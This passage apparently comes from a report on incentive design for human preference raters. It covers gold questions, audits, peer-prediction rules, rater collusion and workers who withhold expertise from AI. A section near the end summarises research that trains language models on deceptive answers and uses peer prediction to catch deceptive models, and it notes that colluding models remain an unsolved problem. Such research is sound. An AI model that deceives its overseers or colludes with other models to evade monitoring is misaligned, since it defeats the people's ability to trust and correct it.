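All three checks are meant to estimate attention. In the simple model from the previous section, a rater reads a share η of the items and flips a coin on the rest. Suppose a rater who reads everything gets 95% of gold questions right. A rater who reads half of the items gets 95% of those right and 50% of the others, or 72.5% overall. The company can therefore estimate a rater's attention from the score.

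Paying raters by checks against known answers works badly if careful people disagree about the answer. If 40% of them would reject the company's answer, a rater who reads everything scores 60% on average and one who reads half and guesses the rest scores 55%, so the company can hardly tell them apart. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) links testing raters against the designers' own answers to one view of the job, in which raters extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. If the company instead wants to know what the public thinks, a bonus for matching its own answers gives raters a reason to hide their views.

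An audit has a similar weakness. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues calculate the chance that rater and expert agree on an item as

½ + 2η·(p − ½)·(q − ½),

where p is the chance that an attentive rater prefers answer A and q is the chance that the expert does.

| Chance of preferring answer A | Agreement if the rater reads everything | Agreement if the rater reads half |
|---|---|---|
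| Rater 95%, expert 95% | 90.5% | 70.3% |
| Rater 60%, expert 60% | 52% | 51% |
| Rater 20%, expert 80% | 32% | 41% |

With items like those in the first row, the company needs to audit about 40 items to tell the careful rater from the careless one with a 5% chance of error either way. With the close calls in the second row, it needs to audit about 27,000. In the last row, the rater and the expert have opposite tastes, so the careless rater looks better than the careful one.

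Liu and colleagues used real preference data to estimate how hard this is. On three of the four datasets, a company would have to audit 100 to 500 items per rater to bring the errors down to a reasonable level, even if it knew exactly how people's preferences were divided on each item. The fourth dataset contained mostly clear choices and required far fewer audits. If a rater judges 1,000 items a week and the company wants a weekly check, it would have to audit a few hundred of them. Liu and colleagues point out that a company that has that much expert time could have the experts do the rating instead, but it would then have to check the experts.

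They propose self-consistency checks because these compare raters only with themselves, so someone with unusual tastes can still pass by giving the same answer twice. If a rater who reads everything repeats an answer 95% of the time, one who reads half does so 72.5% of the time. These are the same figures as in the gold-question example.

But the 95% is probably too high for close calls. In the small study of repeated comparisons in the previous section, people chose the same side only 68% of the time after three days. If careful raters are no more consistent than that, raters who read only half the items would repeat themselves 59% of the time. The company would then learn about as much from one repeated item as from one audited item on which the rater and the expert each had an 80% chance of preferring the same answer. Repeating an item would still be better than auditing a close call,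 but much worse than using a good gold question.

A self-consistency check also misses a shortcut that a rater uses every time. A rater who always picks the longer answer without reading either one would get a perfect score. A gold question can catch this carelessness if the shorter answer is clearly better.

### How large the bonus must be

Suppose a batch of work contains 20 gold questions, and the company pays a bonus to anyone who gets at least 16 right. A rater who reads everything passes 99.7% of the time, and one who reads half passes 31.9% of the time. If reading everything instead of half is as bad for the rater as losing $10, care is worthwhile only if the bonus is at least

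$10 / (0.997 − 0.319) = $14.75.

A bonus of $15 would therefore be enough if raters had only these two choices, but they can also read 80% or 90% of the items. Suppose a rater reads half of the items without any bonus, and reading each further 10% is as bad for the rater as losing $2. The table shows the average bonus minus this loss, for pass marks of 16 and 18.

| Share of items read | Chance of 16 or more right | Net gain, pass mark 16 | Chance of 18 or more right | Net gain, pass mark 18 |
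|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 32% | $4.79 | 6% | $0.87 |
| 60% | 50% | $5.48 | 13% | −$0.07 |
| 70% | 69% | $6.41 | 26% | −$0.16 |
| 80% | 86% | $6.94 | 46% | $0.83 |
| 90% | 96% | $6.47 | 71% | $2.58 |
| 100% | 99.7% | $4.96 | 92% | $3.87 |

With a pass mark of 16, the rater does best by reading about 80% of the items. Reading the rest would cost $4 and raise the chance of the bonus by only 14 percentage points, which is worth about $2. The extra correct answers earn almost nothing, like sales made after a salesperson has reached a bonus threshold.

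Raising the pass mark to 18 makes full attention the best choice for the same $15. But about one in thirteen careful raters then misses the bonus through bad luck. If raters dislike risk, the company has to pay them more to accept it.

### The contract problem

The two 2025 papers by Liu and co-authors study this trade-off as a principal-agent problem. The company announces a payment rule based on n checked items, and the rater then decides how much attention to give.

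If the company could see attention directly, it would pay a fixed fee for the level that is best after allowing for the rater's effort, and the rater would bear no risk. Liu and colleagues study how far short of this ideal contract the company falls when it can see only the n checks.

The shortfall comes mainly from risk. A rater's results on the checks depend partly on luck, and, as in the linear contract, the company has to compensate the rater for this risk. The compensation is roughly proportional to the variance of the pay. More checks reduce the role of luck, so the size of the shortfall depends mainly on how quickly the variance falls as the number of checks, n, grows.

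### Why effort drifts towards the pass mark

If a rater's effort stayed fixed, the risk would disappear very quickly as the number of questions grew. A rater whose true accuracy is 86% might miss an 80% pass mark on 20 questions but would almost never miss it on 2,000. However, the rater can also work this out, and once passing is nearly certain, reading a little less hardly reduces the chance of a bonus. The rater therefore keeps cutting back until any further cut would noticeably raise the chance of failing.

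The next table continues the example with a $15 bonus and a pass mark of 80%. A rater has to read about 67% of the items to score 80% on average.

| Gold questions | Share of items the rater chooses to read | Chance of missing the bonus | Chance of missing it if the rater kept reading 81% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 81% | 13% | 13% |
| 200 | 77% | 3% | 0.5% |
| 2,000 | 71% | 1% | Almost zero |

Better measurement makes this rater less careful. The company can restore the lost effort by raising the pass mark as it adds questions, but the rater will again settle only slightly above the new mark. So some risk of failure remains, and the company has to pay for it.

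Liu and colleagues prove that the shortfall with a pass-or-fail bonus therefore shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n). Going from 200 to 2,000 checks would reduce it to about a quarter of its size. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu and colleagues extend this result to checks that aren't simply right or wrong, such as scores for the quality of answers that raters write.

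### Paying for each correct answer

With linear pay, the bonus rises in proportion to the share of checks that the rater passes. Each correct answer adds the same amount, so there is no pass mark above which a rater can ease off. The variance of an average over n checks falls in proportion to 1/n, and so does the shortfall. Going from 200 to 2,000 checks would cut the shortfall to a tenth.

In the example with 20 gold questions, a rater who reads another 10% of the items gives 0.9 more correct answers on average. At $2.25 per correct answer, that adds about $2.03 in pay, just above the $2 cost of reading them, so the rater reads everything. One unlucky mistake costs a careful rater $2.25, while under the pass-or-fail rule it can cost the whole $15.

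Linear pay has two drawbacks. A rater who reads only half of the items still gets 14.5 gold questions right on average and earns almost $33. The company has to recover this money through lower base pay, which a minimum wage might not allow. Linear pay also gives the company less control over effort. If reading each further 10% of the items costs the rater $2.10 instead of $2, a rater on linear pay has no reason to read more than half, whereas the $15 bonus with a pass mark of 18 still makes full attention the best choice.

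Liu and colleagues also prove that no payment rule can make the shortfall shrink faster than 1/n as checks are added, so linear pay achieves the best possible rate. The result covers only this rate, and with 20 questions a well-chosen pass mark may do just as well.

More informative checks help under either rule. Suppose a company wants raters to read 80% of the items. If careful raters give the same answer to a repeated item 68% of the time rather than 95%, the company needs about 12 times as many repeated items to learn as much about their attention. In simulations, Liu and colleagues found that self-consistency checks generally left a smaller shortfall than expert audits, especially on datasets with many close calls. Their main simulations assumed that careful raters give the same answer 99% of the time, but they report a similar pattern under some other assumptions.

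Some payment rules are much harsher than a pass mark. *Double or Nothing* (2014) proposes one in which workers can skip questions but earn nothing if they answer even one gold question wrong. Each skipped gold question reduces the payment by a fixed fraction. If a skip leaves 80% of the payment, a worker should answer only when at least 80% sure. This rule encourages people to admit what they don't know, but a rater who is 95% accurate and answers all 20 gold questions would earn nothing 64% of the time.

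### When effort comes in only a few levels

Frick, Iijima and Ishii had earlier found a very different result in a model where the agent has only a few possible levels of effort. In that model, a pass-or-fail bonus is the best kind of contract, and the shortfall shrinks exponentially as the number of checks grows.

The difference comes from whether the rater can cut back slightly. If raters can only read everything or half, the company can set a fixed pass mark between 72.5% and 95%, because a careful rater can't choose to read slightly less. Each added question then makes the two levels of effort easier to tell apart. With 20 questions and a pass mark of 16, a careful rater fails about one time in 390. With 40 questions and a pass mark of 32, this falls to about one time in 7,700.

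When raters can choose any level of attention, the company has to discourage them from reading 79% of the items instead of 80%. Raters at these two levels get almost the same scores, so each extra check adds only a little information about which level a rater chose.

A company can't avoid this problem by assuming that attention comes in steps. If the steps are large, the model leaves out levels of attention that might be better for everyone, and if they are small, neighbouring levels are again hard to tell apart. Liu and colleagues consider it more realistic to treat a rater's choice of attention as continuous. That seems right, since a rater can read one fewer item or spend a little less time on each.

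### What the results assume

These models assume that the rater dislikes risk. If the rater cared only about average pay, luck in the checks would do no harm, and a suitable linear rule could reach the ideal contract with a single check. The models also assume that pay has fixed limits, which are wide enough to compensate the rater for any level of effort. A platform with a small bonus budget may not be able to set limits that wide.

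A more demanding assumption is that a single number describes the rater's effort and that the company knows how hard each level of effort is for the rater. A lawyer and a student may find the same task very different, so the same bonus could be too small to make the first careful and larger than necessary for the second. Raters also don't give every item the same attention. They may read short answers properly and skim long ones, and the average score would not show this.

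The models also cover only a single agreement. If the company raises the pass mark whenever raters beat it, raters have the same reason to hold back as any worker who expects a ratchet. The company could avoid this by publishing the pass mark in advance and keeping it for the whole project, though it would first need to know roughly what careful raters score.

### How to choose gold questions

Liu and colleagues conclude that a gold question should have a clear answer, so that a wrong answer shows carelessness and not a different opinion. They also conclude that it should look like the ordinary items, because otherwise raters can concentrate on the gold questions and rush the rest. They suggest using between a few tens and a hundred gold questions. A small set that the company keeps reusing loses its value once raters recognize the questions.

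Writing that many questions by hand would be slow, so the researchers use an existing reward model to pick them from the items awaiting ratings. They select the items for which the model's predicted chance of preferring one answer is closest to 0 or 100%. Experts can then remove any unsuitable ones. The researchers tested a reward model on six preference datasets, looking at the 10% of items in each that the model was most certain about. On most of the datasets, the model's choice matched the recorded preference for more than 90% of these items.

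The two requirements partly conflict, because a rater can get an item with a very clear answer right without much attention. In the milder model of carelessness from the previous section, skimming lowers a rater's accuracy on an obvious choice only from 99% to 94%. Twenty such questions would catch a rater who answers at random but would usually miss one who skims. Yet skimming does more damage on harder items, where the company has no certain answer to check against.

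The reward model may also have faults, such as scoring long answers too highly. It could then select gold questions where the longer answer wins, and raters who always pick the longer answer would pass. An expert reviewing the selection should check the whole set as well as each question, and include some clear cases where the shorter answer is better.

### The experiment on Prolific

Liu and colleagues tried their method on 90 people recruited through Prolific. Each person read nine pairs of answers to sensitive requests, such as how to bully a classmate anonymously, and chose the safer answer in each pair. Two of the nine pairs were checks. Participants received a base payment and could earn a bonus half as large by getting both checks right.

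For 45 people, the checks were two gold questions, pairs for which a reward model gave one answer a more than 99.99% chance of being preferred. The other 45 saw the same pairs with an added instruction to select a particular answer. Survey researchers often use such instructions to find out who is reading. The researchers compared how well the two groups did on the seven ordinary pairs, which also had fairly clear answers.

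| Type of check | Accuracy on ordinary pairs, passed both checks | Accuracy on ordinary pairs, failed at least one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real gold questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed checks | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Passing the real gold questions was a better sign of a good rater than passing the instructed checks, as the theory predicts. An instructed check is easy to spot, and it tests whether people follow an instruction more than whether they judge well. In one pair, the instruction was to choose an answer that explained how to make a former partner feel bad, so someone who skimmed the request but compared the answers carefully for safety would have failed.

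But the evidence for an advantage over instructed checks is weak. With only seven ordinary pairs per person, scores would vary by about 11 points through luck alone. The gap between the two differences is only about four points, and its standard error would be at least five if a third of each group failed the checks. A larger study could easily find no advantage, or a bigger one.

Both groups could earn the same bonus, so the experiment cannot show whether the bonus made anyone more careful. Testing that would require a third group with the same questions and no bonus. The experiment also didn't test whether the ratings produced a better AI system. It does provide some evidence that gold questions can identify good raters, so a company could use these questions to decide whom to keep or whose ratings to trust.

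### Raters who copy an AI system's answers

Gold questions are less useful when a rater can get the right answer from an AI system. Some companies provide an AI assistant that suggests a label for the rater to check. If its suggestions are usually right, a rater who accepts all of them will do well on the gold questions.

Suppose the assistant's suggestions are wrong 5% of the time, and a careful rater catches every mistake. On 20 gold questions, the careful rater gets all 20 right, and a rater who copies the suggestions gets 19 on average. If careful checking is as bad for the rater as losing $10, the company has to pay $10 per correct answer to make checking worthwhile, or $200 in total. If the assistant's error rate falls to 1%, the company has to pay $50 per correct answer, or $1,000 in total.

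In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove that this problem affects every payment rule that depends only on the number of correct answers, as long as pay cannot be negative. More complicated rules may be cheaper than paying per correct answer, but the payment needed to keep raters checking still grows without limit as the assistant's error rate approaches zero.

Their solution is to make the assistant give wrong suggestions on a few randomly chosen tasks whose answers the company knows, and to pay raters a bonus for correcting them. In the example, the company could plant four wrong suggestions and pay $2.50 for each correction. A careful rater would earn $10 and a copier would earn nothing, however accurate the assistant is on other tasks. This result is theoretical and depends on raters being unable to tell planted mistakes from natural ones. Yin and colleagues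 suggest reusing the assistant's past mistakes because they look natural, though the company needs a large enough supply of them.

A company can't plant mistakes in a chatbot that a rater uses privately, as the retail expert did, so it has to find questions that such chatbots get wrong and people get right. A reward model that picks the items it is most certain about will tend to pick ones that chatbots get right, because other AI systems are likely to find those items easy too. The company would then pay its bonus to raters who had copied the chatbot's answers.

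## Paying raters by agreement with one another

Gold questions need known answers, which a company often doesn't have. It can instead give the same item to two raters and pay them when their answers match. This rule, called output agreement, needs no experts and lets the company check raters on every ordinary item. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, traces it to a computer game by von Ahn and Dabbish, in which two randomly matched players saw the same image and earned rewards for describing it the same way.

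Lehmann points out that a player in the game who recognizes an Iberian lynx does better to type "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species. The game rewards players for guessing the most common answer, so the buyer of the labels never learns what the better-informed player knew.

### Why matching can reward a false report

Suppose a company always shows a new model's answer as A and an old model's answer as B. A is better in 80% of cases, and the raters know this. A rater who reads both answers gets the right impression 70% of the time, independently of other raters. So A seems better to each rater in 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of cases, and B in the other 38%.

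Now a rater reads a pair and thinks B is better. Since A usually wins, the chance that A is really better is still

0.8 × 0.3 / 0.38 = 0.632,

and the chance that a second, honest rater will say A is

0.632 × 0.7 + 0.368 × 0.3 = 0.553.

If a match pays $1, an honest report of B earns 44.7 cents on average and a false report of A earns 55.3 cents. A rater who thinks A is better also earns more by saying A. Raters therefore earn the most by saying A every time, without reading anything. As in Prendergast's "yes men" model, the pay rewards raters for correctly guessing someone else's opinion.

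The company could remove this temptation by shuffling the order of the answers. But the same arithmetic applies to any label that raters know is common, such as "safe" rather than "unsafe", and to length, if raters know that the longer answer usually wins.

### Subtracting the agreement that takes no reading

A rater who always says A will match an honest peer 62% of the time. The company can cancel this advantage by taking the score for a match and subtracting the share of all items to which the peer gives that label.

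| Rater's impression | Report | Chance of a match | Peer's frequency of that label | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is better | B | 0.447 | 0.38 | +0.067 |
| B is better | A | 0.553 | 0.62 | −0.067 |
| A is better | A | 0.661 | 0.62 | +0.041 |
| A is better | B | 0.339 | 0.38 | −0.041 |

Honest reports now pay better in both cases. A rater who always says A averages zero, and one who reads and reports honestly averages 0.051 per item.

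This repair belongs to a family of rules called peer prediction, which score a rater's report against other raters' reports when no correct answer is known. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) introduced the method in a different form. The rater reports only A or B, and the system uses that report to predict how likely another rater is to say A. In the example, the predicted probability is 0.553 after a report of B and 0.661 after a report of A. The system then scores the prediction with a formula that gives the best average score to the true probability. A rater who thinks B is better expects the other rater to say A with probability 0.553, so reporting B gives her the best expected score.

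Miller and colleagues proved that honest reporting is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no rater gains by lying if the others are honest. But the company has to know the 80% and the 70% in advance to calculate the predictions.

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, avoided this by asking each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer. Answers score highly when they are more common than people predicted. In the example, when B is better, 70% of raters would say B, but their average prediction would be only 41%. A rater who thinks B is better can therefore gain by saying so, even if they expect to be in the minority. Lehmann notes that the original version needs many answers to each question, but a company may collect only a few ratings per item.

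Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, proposed rewarding two raters for agreeing on a task and subtracting how often they would agree by chance, estimated from their answers to other tasks. This rule needs neither predictions from raters nor a large number of them. Their model also lets raters choose how much effort to make, which earlier models had mostly ignored. They proved that careful reading and honest reporting by everyone is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays raters more. The rule handles only two labels, but later multi-task rules, such as correlated agreement, handle more.

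### What raters can gain together

A Nash equilibrium in which raters are honest protects the company only if raters expect each other to be honest. The next table shows each rater's average score per item when they all follow the same strategy. Scores for Miller and colleagues' method use a common formula, 1 minus the squared error of the prediction. The last row assumes that answer A is the longer one in 62% of cases and that length is unrelated to quality.

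| What all the raters do | Pay for a match | Miller and colleagues' method | Expected agreement subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read and report honestly | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.05 |
| Always say A | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0 |
| Always pick the longer answer | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.47 |

Under the first two rules, the raters earn more if they all say A without reading. This collusion is more stable than the one among the British fruit pickers, each of whom would have gained by speeding up alone. A rater who reports honestly while everyone else says A will match less often and earn less, so the raters don't have to monitor one another to keep the collusion going.

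Subtracting expected agreement removes the reward for giving the same answer every time, but not the reward for following a shared cue. Raters who all pick the longer answer always match, and their labels vary enough to look informative. They earn about nine times as much as honest readers. Dasgupta and Ghosh's proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that a rater who makes no effort can only guess at random.

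They show that honest work becomes essentially the only equilibrium if each task has even a small chance of including a trusted rater. A small chance is enough when the alternative to honesty pays nothing. In the example, though, picking the longer answer pays 0.47 when the other raters do the same. Even if reading took no effort, a rater would gain by reading honestly only if at least 90% of peers were trusted. Well-chosen gold questions would detect this habit much more cheaply.

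### Small rewards and a lot of luck

An average of 0.051 points per item is a weak reward for reading. If reading an item is as bad for the rater as losing 10 cents, the company has to pay about $2 a point to make it worthwhile. A careful rater then earns about $10 on average for 100 items, but luck typically moves this up or down by nearly $10. About one careful rater in seven gets a negative score, which is lower than the average score of someone who never reads. The company would have to cover these losses with base pay.

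Shnayder and Parkes, in *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, link this variability to fairness, risk aversion and how well people can learn from their scores. Burrell and Schoenebeck (2022), in *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, argue that designers should test both whether a rule discourages strategic reports and whether the rewards people end up receiving are fair.

The score also depends on things the rater doesn't control. If A were better in half of the cases instead of 80%, the same careful work would earn 0.08 per item, and if A were better in 95%, it would earn 0.015. In simulations in *Inference Aided Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Mechanism Design in Crowdsourcing* (2018), payments under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule also changed with the mix of true labels and with other workers' behaviour.

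### What people did in experiments

*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) was the first controlled online experiment on a peer prediction rule, with about 2,000 US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. In each round, small groups of players imagined visiting one of two types of house on Halloween. One type gave out M&M's 20% of the time and the other 70%, and both otherwise gave out gummy bears. Each player secretly received a candy and reported its kind to a clown, who paid the players according to how their reports compared. Players couldn't talk to each other, but they could see a summary of the others' past reports.

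In the first version, players earned an average of $0.91 a round if everyone reported honestly and $1.50 if everyone always claimed M&M's. Each player's actual bonus was their average over the rounds. The share of groups in which everyone always claimed M&M's rose from 8% to about 46% over 20 rounds, while at most 5% of groups ended with everyone reporting honestly. When always claiming gummy bears paid the same as always claiming M&M's, 36% of groups settled on gummy bears, which were slightly more common.

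Gao and colleagues then tried rules that removed these easy agreements or paid little for them. Under one rule, uniform claims paid only $0.15, while honesty paid $0.50 on average. Few groups coordinated on uniform claims, but none settled on honesty.

Other players received a flat $0.90 a round, and two-thirds of them were honest throughout. The payment rules designed to encourage honesty therefore did worse than flat pay. But the players on flat pay also played alone, without seeing anyone else's claims, so pay was not the only difference between the groups.

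The experiment was a hard test of peer prediction. Players knew which candy they had, so honesty took no effort, whereas a rater has to read two answers to form an opinion. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) also objects that nobody told the players about the honest equilibrium, though a real buyer would have reason to. The tutorial even described false claims as acceptable. Still, the players found ways to coordinate without talking, so switching off raters' chat may not be enough to prevent collusion. Raters who never see each other's answers would find it harder to coordinate, but they might learn how from their pay.

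Peer prediction has done better where people had to work for their information. Lehmann describes an experiment by Baillon, Peker and van der Zee in which people had to guess which of two boxes of marbles was the true one. They could draw marbles from the true box as evidence, but each draw required an extra unpaid task. People whose pay depended on others' guesses did more of these tasks than those on flat pay, though fewer than those paid for correct guesses. More effort led to better guesses. But in a separate study, a very similar rule, the Bayesian market, made people no more honest than flat pay did.

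Two trials of the peer truth serum, which pays people more for matching each other on a rare answer, found small but significant improvements, one among students grading each other and the other among online workers reporting about themselves. Karger and others found a stronger result in forecasting. They recruited 1,284 people through Prolific and told some of them that they would earn the most by predicting what a group of proven forecasters would say. Those people's forecasts were about as accurate as the forecasts of people paid according to actual outcomes. Because the proven forecasters were known to be skilled, predicting their answers was probably close to predicting the outcomes. Ordinary raters may not see one another as skilled.

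Many other experiments don't explain the rule and simply tell people that honest answers will earn more, which Lehmann calls the intimidation method. In a study by Weaver and Prelec, people who answered a hypothetical question said they would donate 77% of their earnings, while those who really had to donate gave 44%. Among people told that honesty would earn them more, the hypothetical figure was 47%. This large drop is evidence that the claim affects answers, but it is little evidence about the rule behind it. The claim may also be false, since honesty earns the most only if others are honest too. If it is false, raters who work for months and compare their pay could find out.

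Lehmann reviews more than 25 rules and concludes that the evidence for them is "limited and generally weak", so he does not yet recommend using them. He mainly blames their complexity, because a rule can't change people's behaviour if they don't understand how their answers affect their pay. Simple matching is easy to explain, but people who understand it have reason to hide what they know, as the lynx example shows.

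### When the score decides a bonus

Even a rater who understands the rule may do better by lying if the company pays a bonus for scores that reach a threshold. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) points out that under most of these rules, honesty gives the highest score only on average. A rater may therefore accept a lower average score for a better chance of reaching the threshold.

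The peer truth serum divides the reward for a match by how common the label is. In the example, 62% of labels are A and 38% are B, so a match on A earns 1/0.62 = 1.61 points and a match on B earns 1/0.38 = 2.63. Suppose the peers are honest and the company pays a bonus to anyone who scores at least 15.5 points on ten items.

| Strategy | Average score on ten items | Chance of the bonus |
|---|---|---|
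| Read and report honestly | 11.1 | 8% |
| Always say B | 10.0 | 13% |

Always answering B earns less on average, but each match is worth more and the scores vary more. A rater who wants the bonus therefore does best by answering B every time without reading anything.

Zhang and colleagues propose a stricter requirement. For every possible score, an honest rater should be at least as likely to reach or exceed it as a rater using any other strategy. Economists call this first-order stochastic dominance. Honesty is then the rater's best strategy under any payment that rises with the score, wherever the company sets the threshold.

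One way to achieve this is to make each rater's total score determine their chance of winning a single prize. Since a rater either wins the prize or doesn't, the best strategy is the one with the highest average score, which is honesty. But the lottery adds luck. With simple matching on 100 items, it reduces the effect of effort relative to luck to a tenth of what it was.

Their other solution, enforced agreement, fixes how many times each label can appear. Suppose the company allows 62 A's and 38 B's in every 100 reports. If a rater reports 70 A's, the company changes eight randomly chosen A's to B, then pays for matches with a peer. A rater who reports A every time has 38 reports changed and matches about 53 times on average, compared with about 58 for an honest rater.

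The researchers prove that this rule meets the stricter requirement for any fixed numbers of A's and B's. The proof assumes that there are only two labels and that a rater who sees one of them is more likely to have a peer who saw it too. With more than two labels, honesty can still be best on average, but the rule no longer meets the stricter requirement.

In simulations with 50 workers and 500 tasks, enforced agreement with a threshold bonus produced a given level of effort at the lowest total cost of any method tested. Because the workers were simulated, the study doesn't show whether real raters would accept a company changing their answers before scoring them. The guarantee also assumes that the peer is honest. If all the raters instead pick the longer answer, and it is A in 62 of 100 cases, the company changes nothing and their answers match every time.

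### Peer prediction for language models

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies peer prediction to AI systems instead of people. Several language models answer the same question, and a smaller model, called the expert, estimates how likely one model's answer is before and after it is given another's. An answer scores well if it makes the other answers easier to predict. The method doesn't require a known correct answer, and the expert doesn't need to be able to answer the question itself.

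The researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then retrained it to favour answers with high peer prediction scores, and it regained most of the lost accuracy. Retraining with peer prediction worked better than having a 7-billion-parameter model judge the answers directly, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. In separate tests, models that judged answers directly did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold.

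These results are encouraging for checking models that are stronger than any available judge. They provide little evidence about paid raters, who can get tired, skip the reading or share answers. The setting also favoured the method, since only one of the four models that produced answers for the retraining was told to deceive. Qiu and colleagues' main theorems cover models that deceive independently and leave out collusion, which they describe as a difficult problem that needs more research.

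### When the minority is right to disagree

Checking whether raters agree is an attractive way to control quality when an item has a right answer that the company doesn't know, such as whether a long proof contains a mistake. If careful readers tend to find the same mistake, matching reports are evidence of care. Dasgupta and Ghosh had such tasks in mind, and argue that random checks against known answers waste too much effort at the scale needed.

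Under the same payment rule, raters can lose money by answering honestly on matters of taste. Suppose 80% of raters prefer cautious medical advice and 20% prefer direct advice, and the cautious answer appears equally often as A and as B. Each label then has a frequency of 0.5. A careful rater from the majority scores 0.8 − 0.5 = +0.3 per item, while an equally careful one from the minority scores 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. At $1 a point, the minority rater would gain $60 over 100 items by answering as the majority would. *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks* (2016) finds a milder problem under its own rule, where honest answers to subjective questions tend to earn less than honest answers to factual ones.

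In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) argue that this fault is widespread in how developers produce training data. They reviewed 346 papers published between 2020 and 2025 and concluded that minority views often count as errors under majority votes and agreement scores. In one study they cite, changing the members of a simulated jury altered 14% of the verdicts on whether comments were toxic. They also describe workers who suppress their own views and guess "what the requester wants" because they fear not being paid.

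Their review brings together many examples but doesn't estimate how much disagreement is legitimate and how much comes from carelessness. It set out to study barriers to justice in data work, so it is a better source on the harm that agreement rules do than on the errors they prevent. Most of its evidence on majority votes concerns how developers combine labels, which is a separate decision from how they pay for them. For example, a company could pay a flat rate and still discard every minority view, or pay for agreement on factual items and keep the full range of answers on the rest.

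Munir and colleagues recommend asking raters for their reasons and letting them discuss difficult cases. This could distinguish a considered minority view from a careless rating. But raters who can discuss a case can also settle on an answer together, so a company that wants them to discuss cases should not pay them for agreeing.

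## Withholding expertise from AI systems that could replace the worker

The payment rules in the last two sections assume that the effort involved is a rater's only reason not to give a good answer, but a rater can also lose future work by giving one. A tax adviser who shows an AI system how she handles a difficult client may help it to replace her. She therefore has a reason to give a competent answer that leaves out the expertise that makes her worth hiring, and a small bonus for accuracy won't outweigh that reason.

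Most of the research on this problem concerns employees. *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) uses the term "knowledge supply" for the part of a worker's expertise that is on record and could be used to train an AI system. Call centres, for example, have long recorded calls to check quality. An employer can now use the same recordings to train a chatbot to handle angry customers the way its best agents do, and can keep using the chatbot after those agents leave.

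### What workers say they would hold back

In early 2025, Cullen and colleagues surveyed 1,038 full-time US workers through Prolific. More than 80% said they knew things about dealing with clients that their employer had not recorded. About 60% had useful work information in personal messages, and a similar share had some in personal AI accounts. Only 9% correctly answered all three questions about how much AI developers depend on such knowledge.

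Each participant then watched one of two short videos, chosen at random. Both described AI systems that handle customer service, expense reports and presentations, but only one explained that employers can train these systems on records of how people work.

| Unwilling to | Ordinary video | Video about worker data |
|---|---|---|
| Record a demonstration of their skills | 12.2% | 14.7% |
| Document their work in detail | 9.7% | 14.0% |
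| Accept more monitoring | 19.5% | 24.2% |
| Share work information from personal messages | 18.2% | 23.9% |
| Share their personal AI prompts | 17.9% | 24.0% |

The average refusal rate rose from 12.8% to 17.2%. Cullen and colleagues call this a 35% increase, which is correct but makes a change of about four percentage points sound large. The video also raised the share who would use official channels less if their employer monitored them, from 18% to 23%, though this increase is significant only at the 10% level. The video barely changed how many said they would work more slowly or less well.

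These answers are only stated intentions, and people who have just watched a warning may guess what the researchers expect. The second video told viewers both that employers own the data and that an AI system can go on using a worker's expertise after the worker leaves, so the results show the effect of the whole warning rather than either claim alone.

### Choices with money at stake

Many people on Prolific earn a meaningful part of their income from surveys, and an AI system that imitates survey takers could replace them. Cullen and colleagues therefore asked participants to let them use that day's answers to build such a system. They offered no payment. Among participants who saw the ordinary video, 95% agreed, compared with 92% of those who saw the warning.

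Participants also said what they would charge for a 100-minute survey to train such a system. The average was $49 after the ordinary video and $63 after the warning, but the difference isn't statistically significant. Other participants, also chosen at random, read that the researchers might use someone else's data if the price was too high. With this competition in mind, they asked for much less, averaging $37 after the ordinary video and $42 after the warning.

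A later version of the paper (March 2026) contains stronger evidence. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*, that version reports a study of 971 Prolific participants who could earn a $10 bonus by sharing their past survey data. Of those who saw the warning, 41% refused, compared with 25% of the others. If the groups were equal in size, the standard error of that difference would be about three percentage points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. People who saw the warning were also less willing to take future surveys at their existing pay.

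Giving up $10 is better evidence than a stated intention. But a quarter of participants refused even without the warning, so other concerns, such as privacy, probably matter too. Most of those who saw the warning still took the money. Refusing a researcher is also easier than refusing an employer.

In *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied knowledge closer to professional expertise. They gave 61 people who worked in management, sales, human resources and marketing a realistic problem from their own field, such as an employee's private complaint about a manager. A language model then summarized the knowledge in their answers, and participants decided whether to allow its reuse. Of the 31 asked about reuse by other professionals, 30 agreed, compared with 23 of the 30 asked about reuse by AI systems.

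The gap is statistically significant, but with so few participants, it could really be much smaller or larger. The results were broadly similar when participants decided whether to contribute to what they were told was a real repository. Those asked about AI expected to lose more of the influence that came with their expertise, and five of them mentioned being replaced, compared with one in the other group. Some gave other reasons for refusing, such as doubting that AI could handle a situation that required empathy.

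### How recordings weaken a worker's position

Cullen and colleagues use a model with one employer, several workers and two periods to explain why workers withhold expertise. The employer records the workers in the first period and can train an AI system on the recordings for the second. The employer cannot write a contract for knowledge it doesn't yet know the workers have, and neither side can commit in advance to second-period pay.

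Suppose two workers each produce $100 per period, and each earns half of what the employer gains by having that worker. Without AI, an empty post produces nothing, so each worker earns $50.

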